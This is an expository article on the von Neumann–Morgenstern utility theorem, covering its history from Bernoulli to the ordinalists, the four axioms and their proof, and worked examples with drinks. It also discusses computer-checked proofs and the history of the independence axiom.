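# The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem: representing preferences and optimising a utility function

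## Utility before 1944, and what it means to represent a preference

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated it in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and added a proof to the second edition in 1947. They showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, called axioms, then each possible outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Conversely, if an agent's preferences always follow such averages, they must meet the axioms.

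The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. The theorem does not require the agent to know the utility numbers or store them internally. Much of the later debate about the theorem, first among economists and philosophers and then among AI researchers, depends on this point.

### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a bet on a coin toss or an operation with a known success rate. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. An agent's preference relation specifies, for every pair of options, whether the agent prefers the first, prefers the second or is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

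Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* gives the example of a raffle with 10,000 tickets at five euros each, in which the winner gets a holiday in Greece and the ticket money back. Suppose that, for some buyer, the holiday has utility 60,000 and losing five euros has utility −7. The expected utility of a ticket is then 60,000 × 1/10,000 + (−7) × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If keeping the money has utility 0, the ticket is the worse option. What the 60,000 and the −7 measure is controversial.

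Expected value, an older idea, is the same sum with amounts of money in place of utilities. In the first published treatise on the subject (1657), the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens imagined someone hiding three shillings in one hand and seven in the other. He reasoned that the right to pick a hand is worth five shillings. For the next half century most scholars in the field agreed that the fair price of a gamble is its expected value.

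### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg problem

In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice game for which this rule gave an absurd price. Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, simplified it in 1728 to a game with a coin. Peter tosses the coin until it lands heads. Paul receives 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first toss contributes ½ × 1 to the expected value, the second ¼ × 2, and the third ⅛ × 4. Each possible toss adds half a ducat, and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the sum is infinite. Yet Nicolaus observed that any reasonable person would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for twenty ducats.

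Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed the best-known answer in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. It appeared in Latin in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the problem its name, and in English in 1954. Bernoulli began with a very poor man who holds a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If he was right about both, the ticket's value must depend on who holds it, and specifically on the utility that the money would yield to that person.

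To turn this into a calculation Bernoulli supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so that one more ducat counts half as much to someone twice as rich. In symbols, a gain of dx to a person with wealth x brings utility b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up the small gains from a starting wealth a to a larger wealth x gives b·log(x/a). One then averages these logarithms instead of the ducats. For a player who owns a ducats, the St Petersburg game is worth the sum D that satisfies

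log(a + D) = ½ log(a + 1) + ¼ log(a + 2) + ⅛ log(a + 4) + …

Each step halves the probability and doubles the prize, but doubling the prize adds only a roughly constant amount to its logarithm, so the right-hand side is finite. Bernoulli found the game worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, and about three, four and six to people who own ten, a hundred and a thousand ducats.

The same logarithm implies that people should turn down fair bets. If two players each have 100 ducats and stake 50 on an even chance, each will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats. By Bernoulli's rule, that prospect is worth the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats, so taking the bet leaves each player worse off by the equivalent of more than 13 ducats.

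Bernoulli offered the logarithm as a hypothesis about most people, and allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Cramer had earlier tried the square root of the prize, which gives the game a value of about 2.9 ducats. Neither function resolves the paradox in general because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, it returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the shrinking value of additional money. With the logarithm, a prize of e to the power 2ⁿ ducats on the nth toss is enough.

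How Bernoulli and Cramer understood utility matters more for the history of the theorem. Both took it to be a benefit that comes in amounts, and they used these amounts to explain why sensible people choose as they do. Cramer wrote that a gigantic prize would give him no more pleasure than ten or twenty million ducats, and Bernoulli wrote of the utility a person obtains from wealth.

### Pareto and the ordinalists

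Economists took up Bernoulli's theory only in the 1870s, when they were beginning to explain prices in terms of utility. By the 1890s they had found that it was unclear what the numbers in a utility function meant, how to measure them, or what their unit was (Moscati, 2005, *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*). In 1892 the American economist Irving Fisher tried to derive a measure from people's economic choices. He admitted that his method worked only if the utility of each good did not depend on how much a person had of the others, which is untrue of goods such as bread and butter.

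The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto decided to do without the measure. Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, traces the change to a talk of December 1898 and a paper of 1900. Pareto's procedure was to ask a person which combinations of two goods are equally good, without asking why. On a graph with one good on each axis, each set of equally good combinations forms a line called an indifference curve. All points on a curve get the same number, and curves the person prefers get higher numbers. Any numbers that meet these conditions will do. Pareto called the result "an arbitrary numerical index".

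Francis Edgeworth, who invented indifference curves, had assumed that utility exists and deduced the curves from it. Pareto instead started from the curves as facts of experience and derived the index from them. Once economists had the record of someone's preferences, they needed nothing more from the person. Pareto wrote that the person "may even disappear, provided he leaves us this photo of his tastes" (quoted in Cirillo, *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*).

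Pareto's successors became known as ordinalists because they held that utility gives only an order, so any change to the numbers that preserves the order yields an equally good index. Suppose an index gives 0 to no coffee, 5 to one cup and 8 to two cups. The second cup adds less than the first. Squaring the numbers gives 0, 25 and 64, which preserves the order, but now the second cup adds more than the first. An ordinalist can therefore attach no meaning to the claim that extra units of a good bring less and less utility, and Bernoulli's argument rests on a claim of that form. Pareto was not consistent about this and, as Moscati notes, went on referring to decreasing marginal utility. In the 1930s John Hicks, Roy Allen and Paul Samuelson set out to make the theory consistently ordinal, and by the early 1940s expected utility had few supporters left among economists.

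The ordinalists drew on positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningless unless observation or proof could settle it. Few philosophers now accept positivism in that form, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophical text on decision theory, still defends the ordinalists' question. People don't have numbers in their heads, so if it is correct to say that an outcome has utility 5 for someone, some non-numerical fact about that person must make it correct.

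### Representation, and what temperature has to do with it

For a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the three drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and then of 100, 0 and −8. An ordinalist considers both sets equally legitimate. Each represents the person's preferences, meaning that its numbers rank the options in the same order as the person does. Tea's higher number in the second set does not mean that the person likes tea more.

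Which set one uses matters only when the options include lotteries. A person might be offered either coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and milk. On the first set of numbers, the toss has expected utility (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as coffee. On the second, it has (100 − 8)/2 = 46, against 0 for coffee. On a third set, 3, 2.5 and 1, coffee is the better choice. All three sets rank the drinks identically, so if only the order of the utilities is meaningful, maximising expected utility means choosing whatever an arbitrary set of numbers happens to favour.

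Expected utility therefore needs more than an ordinal scale, on which only the order is a matter of fact. It needs an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first only in Celsius, but the step from the first to the second equals the step from the second to the third on both scales. People choose the zero and the unit of an interval scale by convention, and after that the comparison of differences is a matter of fact. Length has a stronger scale, called a ratio scale, on which only the unit is conventional, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

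Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a positive affine transformation, a change from u to au + b with a greater than zero. Applying one to a utility function changes the expected utility of every lottery from E to aE + b, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. If 3, 2 and 1 become 50, 40 and 30, the toss between tea and milk is still exactly as good as coffee. An interval scale is therefore enough for expected utility, and there is no need to find a true zero of utility or say that tea is worth twice as much as coffee.

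Defenders of expected utility did have to explain how to choose between sets of numbers that give the same ranking. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If tea is set at 1 and coffee at 0 by convention, milk could be −1 or −7, since both fit the ranking. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty supply the missing information. A person who follows expected utility will be indifferent between coffee and an even chance of tea or milk if milk is −1, but if milk is −7, the chance of tea must be seven in eight. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea in a simpler form, and he and Morgenstern built their theorem on it.

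The ordinalists were less opposed to cardinal utility than the usual story suggests. In *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati (2013) finds that economists arrived at the present notion of cardinal utility only during the ordinalist decades. It came out of a debate, which Pareto began, over whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another as well as the combinations themselves.

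### Four readings of "maximises expected utility"

The sentence "this agent maximises expected utility" can mean four different things, and people often move between them without notice.

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility can mean that numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that ranking lotteries by their expected utility reproduces the agent's own ranking. This is the sense in which the theorem applies directly to an agent. A clerk might choose by looking up each pair of options in a written list. If the entries satisfy the axioms, the clerk's preferences have an expected-utility representation, even though the clerk never calculates expected utility.

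An economist who uses the sentence may mean only that a model with a utility function predicts the agent's choices. This is an as-if model, meant to predict choices without describing how anyone makes them. Its success is a matter of degree, since it may forecast who buys insurance well enough to be useful even if the buyers' preferences over more unusual lotteries violate an axiom.

The process claim is that the agent chooses by multiplying its utilities by its probabilities, summing the results, and taking the option with the largest total. The clerk example shows that preferences can fit a utility function without any such process. Conversely, someone who does this calculation for every decision but often makes arithmetic mistakes may make choices that no utility function fits.

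Finally, the sentence can express the standard that a rational agent ought to choose this way. Moscati points out that a person may agree that buying the raffle ticket is not sensible and buy it anyway. The theorem alone does not establish the standard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual argument for it, which adds the premises that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the function the theorem yields is the agent's true utility function. Someone who accepts the theorem can still reject either premise.

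Bernoulli mixed several of these readings. He called it irrational to stake any part of one's fortune on a fair game, but he also held that his propositions "harmonize perfectly with experience" and that a judicious person might have applied much of his theory by natural instinct. Since the 1970s, philosophers including David Lewis have read expected utility as a formal version of the everyday idea that people act on their desires and beliefs, with utilities standing for the desires. Moscati considers that reading debatable and thinks expected utility is best understood as an as-if model, while granting that there is no consensus on whether utility functions correspond to anything in decision makers' minds. The following sections keep the four readings separate because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

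## The theorem of 1944–1947, its proof and a worked example

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem bears directly on only one of the four readings of "this agent maximises expected utility", namely that there are numbers that reproduce the agent's ranking of lotteries. Textbooks now usually give a version that is easier to prove, with a finite set of outcomes and axioms that differ from the original ones.

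### The four axioms

Let p, q and r be lotteries over the same outcomes, and let p(x) be the probability of outcome x in lottery p. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery an agent faces when it plays p with probability α and q otherwise, so outcome x has probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). For example, an equal mixture of coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and milk gives a 50% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of each of the other two. Write p ≻ q when the agent prefers p to q, p ∼ q when it is indifferent, and p ≽ q when one or the other holds. The axioms are then:

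- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then for some α between 0 and 1, αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q.
- Independence: for any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Completeness and transitivity together mean that the agent can rank all lotteries in one order, with ties allowed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness.

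Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability is small enough to offset them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern defended it on the grounds that any outcome's influence can be made as weak as desired by making its probability small enough. Consider an agent that always minimises its chance of death and looks at money only to break ties. It prefers ten euros to one euro, and one euro to death. But no mixture of ten euros and death is as good as one euro to this agent, because any chance of death makes the mixture worse. Its preferences satisfy the other three axioms but have no expected-utility representation.

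Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries p and q with the same third lottery r, in the same proportions, should not change how the agent ranks them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets r or gets to choose between p and q. The choice makes no difference if the coin gives r, so the agent should choose as it would between p and q alone.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for every pair of lotteries,

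p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. Given one such function u, the others are exactly its positive affine transformations.

### The proof

One direction is short. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, and write U(p) for the expected utility of p. Real numbers have a complete and transitive order, so the agent's preferences do too. The expected utility of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of expected utilities:

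U(αp + (1 − α)r) = αU(p) + (1 − α)U(r).

When each of p and q is mixed with r, the term (1 − α)U(r) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which gives independence. For continuity, suppose U(p) > U(q) > U(r). Then the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is as good as q when α = (U(q) − U(r)) / (U(p) − U(r)).

The converse takes more work because we have to construct the numbers from the preferences alone. Since there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can rank them all, there is a best outcome B and a worst outcome W, possibly with ties. No lottery is better than getting B for certain, because we can turn any lottery into B for certain by replacing its outcomes with B one at a time. Each replacement changes only one component of a mixture, so by independence it makes the lottery no worse. By the same argument, no lottery is worse than getting W for certain. If the agent is indifferent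 between B and W, it is therefore indifferent among all lotteries, and any constant function represents its preferences. We therefore assume from here on that B ≻ W.

The next step is to prove monotonicity, the claim that among lotteries between B and W the agent always prefers a higher chance of B. Write [α] for the lottery that gives B with probability α and W otherwise. Independence gives [α] ≻ W for any α above 0, because mixing B with W gives [α], while mixing W with W gives W. Now take a probability β smaller than α. The lottery [β] is a mixture of [α] and W, with weight β/α on [α]. For example, a 25% chance of an 80% chance of B is a 20% chance of B. Since [β] replaces part of [α] with W, which is worse than [α], independence gives [α] ≻ [β].

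If a lottery p lies strictly between B and W, continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between p and [α] for some α. If p is as good as B, then α = 1, and if p is only as good as W, then α = 0. This α is unique because, by monotonicity, the agent is never indifferent between two different chances of B. We call α the calibrating probability of p and write it U(p). Monotonicity also implies that the agent prefers p to q exactly when U(p) is greater than U(q).

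It remains to show that U(p) is an expected value. Let u(x) be the calibrating probability of getting x for certain. Take any lottery p and replace each outcome x with [u(x)], which the agent likes exactly as much. By independence, the agent likes the resulting lottery exactly as much as p. This new lottery selects x with probability p(x), then gives B with probability u(x) and W otherwise. Its overall chance of B is Σ p(x)u(x), so the calibrating probability of p is U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x). The same argument shows that U is linear, meaning that the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture.

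Uniqueness takes only one more line. Suppose that v is another utility function whose expected values represent the same preferences. Since the agent is indifferent between x and [u(x)], both must have the same expected value under v:

v(x) = u(x)v(B) + (1 − u(x))v(W) = (v(B) − v(W))u(x) + v(W).

This has the form au + b, where a = v(B) − v(W) is positive because the agent prefers B to W. If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, both functions are constant and differ only by b.

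### Tea, coffee and milk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated their method in a footnote about a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To learn which of these two preferences is stronger, they proposed offering the person a cup of coffee or a glass that will contain tea or milk with equal probability. If the person takes the coffee, von Neumann and Morgenstern count the preference for coffee over milk as the stronger.

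Suppose the person takes the coffee, and further questions show that they are indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk. If tea has utility 1 and milk has utility 0, then coffee has utility 0.6, its calibrating probability. The step from milk to coffee (0.6) is larger than the step from coffee to tea (0.4), which agrees with the answer to the 50–50 question.

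With these numbers one can work out choices the person has not yet faced. For example, the person might have to choose between a coin toss for coffee or milk and a 25% chance of tea with milk otherwise. The coin toss has expected utility ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.30, and the chance of tea has expected utility 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the person should prefer the coin toss. The same conclusion follows from the axioms without any utilities. By independence, the person is indifferent to replacing the coffee in the coin toss with a 60% chance of tea and milk otherwise. The coin toss then gives a 30% chance of tea with milk otherwise, which by monotonicity is better than a 25% chance.

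Multiplying each utility by 50 and adding 20 gives 70 for tea, 50 for coffee and 20 for milk. The coin toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35, and the chance of tea has 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 20 = 32.5, so the coin toss is still better. Squaring the original utilities, which is not an affine transformation, reverses the choice, because the coin toss then scores 0.18 and the chance of tea 0.25.

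### Proofs checked by computer

Two groups have verified proofs of the theorem with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows by explicit rules of logic. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the axioms are necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many outcomes. Their lemmas follow much the same steps as the proof above, and the order in which they add assumptions shows what each step needs. They proved monotonicity from completeness, transitivity and independence alone. They then assumed finitely many outcomes to get a best and a worst outcome, and used continuity only to get the calibrating probability.

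The more recent proof is by Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, who used the proof assistant Lean and covered uniqueness as well as existence. Li's continuity axiom provides one mixture of p and r that is better than q and another that is worse, but does not assume an exact point of indifference. The calibrating probability is the greatest lower bound of the mixing probabilities at which the mixture is better than q, and Li proved that the agent is indifferent between q and the mixture at that probability.

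However, the axiom as Li printed it is too strong. It applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, including when q and p are the same lottery. In that case it requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be better than p itself, but independence implies the opposite, as one of Li's lemmas shows. The printed axioms can therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries. Li's example, in which someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village, does not satisfy them. The existence proof is correct, but its conclusion is trivial for these axioms, since a constant function represents complete indifference.

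The fix is to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, as in the usual statement, and to treat ties separately. The theorem is not in doubt. A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, so people still have to check whether those axioms are the intended ones.

### The axioms of 1944 and the missing independence condition

The 1944 axioms look different from the modern ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a system of abstract objects u, v, w, ..., which they called utilities. The relation u > v expresses preference, and the operation αu + (1 − α)v expresses mixing with probability α, where 0 < α < 1. They numbered the axioms in three groups.

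| 1944 axiom | Content | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 3:A:a | For any u and v, exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds | Completeness |
| 3:A:b | If u > v and v > w, then u > w | Transitivity |
| 3:B:a and 3:B:b | Mixing u with something better gives something better than u, and mixing it with something worse gives something worse | A consequence of independence |
| 3:B:c and 3:B:d | If w lies between u and v, then some mixture of u and v is below w and some mixture is above it | Continuity |
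| 3:C:a | The order in which one names the parts of a mixture makes no difference | Part of the definition of a lottery |
| 3:C:b | Mixing in two steps is the same as mixing once with the combined probabilities | Part of the definition of a lottery |

Modern lists omit the 3:C axioms because economists now define a lottery as a set of outcomes with probabilities. Under this definition, a half chance of a 60% chance of tea is the same lottery as a 30% chance of tea. Parsert and Kaliszyk therefore proved both axioms as facts about probability, before they introduced any preferences. The assumption that an agent does not care how many stages a gamble has is now part of the definition.

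Independence is harder to find in the 1944 list. The closest axioms, 3:B:a and 3:B:b, concern only mixtures of two things with each other, not what happens when both are mixed with a third. Yet the theorem is false without independence, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is correct. This puzzled readers for several years after the book appeared.

Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, reconstructed how economists solved the puzzle. The letters u and v each stand for a whole class of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, rather than for an individual lottery. This is why axiom 3:A:a has an equals sign where the modern version has indifference. In the drinks example, coffee for certain and a 60% chance of tea are two different lotteries, but in the 1944 system they are a single object, written here as c. Milk is written as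 m.

In the expression ½c + ½m, c can be read as coffee or as the 60% chance of tea. The first reading gives a coin toss between coffee and milk, and the second gives a 30% chance of tea with milk otherwise. The expression can stand for only one object, so the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries. Writing the expression down therefore assumes independence for the case of indifference, which together with the listed axioms yields the rest of independence. A person who liked coffee and the 60% chance of tea equally, but preferred the 30% chance of tea to the coin toss, would not violate any axiom on the 1944 list. The list could not describe such a person, because mixing would have no definite result.

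Von Neumann and Morgenstern moved from lotteries to classes in two sentences of the book. They wrote that people can combine imagined events with probabilities and that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". They compared this to adding masses in physics. Fishburn and Wakker point out that adding masses makes sense only because experiments show that replacing an object with another of equal mass never changes the total mass. No comparable fact supports mixing utilities, and many experiments have found people who violate the corresponding condition for utilities.

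The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Neither presented it as new. Marschak had circulated a working paper in 1948, the statistician Herman Rubin had included a version in a 1949 paper, and the condition seems to have been common knowledge among their colleagues by then. Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained in a December 1949 memo that the utilities in the book could be classes of indifferent options and that this reading required an additional axiom. Few people noticed the memo. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud made the same observation in a short note in *Econometrica* in 1952, the first published explanation of where the book had assumed independence.

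In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrongly claimed that conditions like 3:B:a and 3:B:b were enough for expected utility. Paul Samuelson, who had learned of the independence axiom from Marschak, convinced Savage of the error in letters in 1950. Savage convinced Samuelson that the full axiom was a reasonable demand on a rational agent. Many later writers wrongly credited Samuelson with inventing the axiom, perhaps because an editorial note in *Econometrica* had done so.

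Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their third edition, in 1953, that their discussion of natural operations already covered what mattered in the "Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'". In a sense they were right, but the point was hard to find in their text. Fishburn and Wakker think it unfortunate that they took classes as the basic objects, because the choices we can observe are between lotteries. The version most common today, which states independence outright for lotteries, comes from a 1967 paper by the economist N. E. Jensen.

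### The same ranking from a different calculation

The uniqueness part of the theorem applies only to utility functions whose expected values represent the agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this restriction explicit. They required the numbers assigned to lotteries to preserve the order of preference, and the number for a mixture to be the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Without the second requirement, any change to the numbers that preserves their order gives an equally good representation.

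One such change is to replace each lottery's expected utility with its exponential. Since the exponential of a sum is a product,

exp(Σ p(x)u(x)) = Π g(x)^p(x), where g(x) = e^u(x).

The right-hand side is a geometric mean weighted by the probabilities: each outcome's number g is raised to the power of its probability, and the results are multiplied. Someone who ranked lotteries by this mean would use different numbers from an expected-utility maximiser, and would multiply instead of adding, but would rank every pair of lotteries the same way.

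Rescaling the drinks' utilities first gives whole-number values of g, such as 32 for tea, 8 for coffee and 1 for milk. The coin toss between coffee and milk then has a value of the square root of 8 × 1, or about 2.83, and the 25% chance of tea has a value of the fourth root of 32, or about 2.38.

| Lottery | Expected utility (tea 1, coffee 0.6, milk 0) | Rescaled (tea 70, coffee 50, milk 20) | Geometric mean (tea 32, coffee 8, milk 1) |
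|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 70 | 32 |
| Coffee | 0.6 | 50 | 8 |
| Tea or milk, 50–50 | 0.5 | 45 | 5.66 |
| Coffee or milk, 50–50 | 0.30 | 35 | 2.83 |
| 25% tea, otherwise milk | 0.25 | 32.5 | 2.38 |
| Milk | 0 | 20 | 1 |

All three columns put the lotteries in the same order, but not with the same spacing. The step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea in the first two columns, but much smaller in the last, 7 against 24. Preferences alone do not determine which spacing is correct. The first is correct only because we have decided to rank lotteries by weighted averages. The multiplicative numbers also have a uniqueness result. Replacing u with au + b raises g to the power a and multiplies it by a positive constant, so among representations by geometric mean, g is unique up to changes of that kind.

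Mathematicians had studied averages of this kind before 1944. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Nagumo and Kolmogorov showed in separate papers of 1930 that, under mild conditions, a general notion of average always has the same form. One applies some increasing function u to each number, takes the ordinary mean, and then applies the inverse of u. If u is the logarithm, as it was for Bernoulli, the result is the geometric mean. The main condition in both papers was that replacing each number in a subset with that subset's average leaves the overall average unchanged. This condition is closely related to independence, and Fishburn and Wakker find the mathematics of the expected-utility theorem already present in these papers, although they contain nothing about preferences.

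### Three ways to produce one set of preferences

Suppose that three machines choose drinks for the person in the example, and that all probabilities are whole percentages.

One machine stores a number for each drink (1, 0.6 and 0). Given two lotteries, it multiplies each drink's number by its probability, adds up the results for each lottery and picks the lottery with the larger total.

Another machine looks up its answers in a table, like the clerk with the written list. There are 5,151 lotteries over three drinks with probabilities in whole percentages, so the table needs about 13.3 million entries, one for each pair of different lotteries.

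The remaining machine uses a drawing of a triangle whose corners stand for tea, coffee and milk. Each lottery is a point in the triangle, the centre of gravity of weights placed on the corners in proportion to the three probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also used this comparison to explain mixing. A straight line runs from the coffee corner to the point on the opposite edge for a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk. All lotteries on this line are as good as coffee, because mixing two equally good lotteries gives a third that is just as good. Mixing the lotteries on the line with some fixed lottery shifts and shortens the line without turning it. By independence, the lotteries on the shifted line are also equally good, so every set of equally good lotteries lies on a line parallel to the first.

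This machine compares two lotteries by drawing a line through one of them, parallel to the coffee line, and checking whether the other lies on the tea side or the milk side. The coin toss between coffee and milk is the midpoint of the coffee–milk edge. The parallel line through it crosses the milk–tea edge at the point for a 30% chance of tea. The lottery with a 25% chance of tea lies on the milk side of this line, so the machine picks the coin toss.

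The triangle also shows how much weaker than independence the 3:B axioms are when applied directly to lotteries. Suppose the lines of equally good lotteries were straight but fanned out instead of running parallel. A mixture of a better and a worse lottery would still fall between the two, as 3:B:a and 3:B:b require, but independence would fail. According to Fishburn and Wakker, economists have developed models of this type since 1983 as alternatives to expected utility.

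The three machines make the same choice from every pair, so they have the same preference relation. The theorem takes only a preference relation as input, so it assigns all three the same utility function, with the same freedom to rescale it, and cannot show which machine is making the choices. The machines do differ in how they have to be updated. If the person comes to like coffee less, changing one number in the calculating machine corrects every comparison that involves coffee, and redrawing one line does the same on the triangle. In the table, someone has to rewrite every affected entry, and if they miss some, the machine's preferences may no longer satisfy the axioms. To find out how an agent chooses, one would need this kind of evidence about its internal workings or about how its choices change under interference.

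The proof describes a procedure that an observer can use to measure utilities. Once the observer knows which outcomes are best and worst, finding the utility of any other outcome means finding its calibrating probability. Each question of the form "coffee, or this chance of tea with milk otherwise?" can halve the range in which that probability lies, so ten questions locate it to within a thousandth. After that, if the axioms hold, the observer can predict nearly every choice among lotteries over these outcomes. The procedure also works on the table of 13.3 million entries, which the ranking of the drinks and the number 0.6 summarise completely. Such regularity in a table that large needs an explanation, but the theorem shows only that the summary exists. Whoever filled in the table may have calculated expected utilities, or may have used a triangle and a ruler.

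The theorem does limit how an agent can be making its choices. An agent that always chooses by calculating expected utilities without error must have preferences that satisfy the axioms. If an agent's preferences over some set of lotteries violate them, it is not choosing that way with those outcomes and probabilities. It may still be calculating expected utilities but making errors, or distinguishing between outcomes that the observer treats as the same.

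## What von Neumann and Morgenstern said their result did not show

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated many of the limits of their theorem in the first chapter of their book. They were writing about games and treated utility as a preliminary. In section 2.1.1 they wrote that the difficulty of describing utility as a number was not among their main concerns, and that their standpoint on it would be "mainly opportunistic".

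The opportunism was in assuming, for most of the book, that every consumer and firm pursues a single monetary good, which they can divide and transfer without limit and whose quantity equals the satisfaction it brings. The theorem does not require so strong an assumption. Someone whose utility is logarithmic in money, as Bernoulli proposed, satisfies all the axioms but violates it. In 3.1.1 von Neumann and Morgenstern called their treatment "high handed" and excused it as a way of taking one difficulty at a time. They then used the theorem to argue that one part of it, treating utility as a number, was less radical than economists thought. The word "opportunistic" therefore applies mainly to the money assumption and is weak evidence that they took the axioms lightly.

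### Completeness as "a question of fact"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In section 3.3.4 they thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person sometimes can neither say which of two options is better nor say that they are equally good. They considered how often this happens, in individuals and in organisations, to be "a question of fact" that deserved further study.

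Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the completeness axiom because their opponents needed it too. An ordinalist who draws indifference curves assumes that the person can compare every combination of goods, because without this the curves do not exist. But once all combinations are comparable, adding lotteries gives a numerical utility and makes the curves superfluous. In section 3.7.2 they added that the assumption about lotteries is the safer of the two, since anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine facing each with a given probability.

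This is a good reply to an ordinalist, but it doesn't work against someone who rejects completeness. It also understates the extra step. The axioms require more than imagining a mixture of two situations, which is easy. They mix whole classes of equally good lotteries, and Fishburn and Wakker showed that this already assumes independence for the case of indifference.

Dropping completeness would mean changing axiom 3:A:a so that at most one of "better", "worse" and "equal" holds, instead of exactly one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a mathematical theory is still possible with some changes to the other axioms, and that it leads to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". For example, a patient might score treatments separately for length of life and for comfort, and prefer one to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. This patient has no preference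 between a treatment that scores 8 and 3 and another that scores 5 and 6. A lottery over treatments would get an average on each score, but no single number would rank the lotteries. They considered this set-up more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

### Hazy people and perfect calculators

In section 3.3.5, von Neumann and Morgenstern took up the objection that ordinary people do not measure their utilities exactly. They agreed that the ordinary person conducts economic life "in a sphere of considerable haziness". But they replied that people are just as vague about light, heat and muscular effort, and physicists still had to measure those. People later came to use these measurements in everyday life. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that something similar might happen in economics, and that a better theory might then change how people live.

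So von Neumann and Morgenstern did not claim that the people around them chose by calculating utilities. If people ever did choose this way, it would be because they had learned to from the theory.

In their theory of games, but not in their axioms for utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that every participant is completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation and can carry out every statistical and mathematical operation that this knowledge allows (3.8.1). Economists had written a good deal about this assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern declined to enter the discussion because it was "too vast and too difficult", but they thought that their work contributed to it indirectly. Economists often blamed incomplete information for phenomena such as discrimination, yet the theory of games produces these phenomena among fully informed players. Von Neumann and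 Morgenstern concluded that the phenomena have nothing to do with incomplete information. This goes too far, since the model shows only that they can occur without it.

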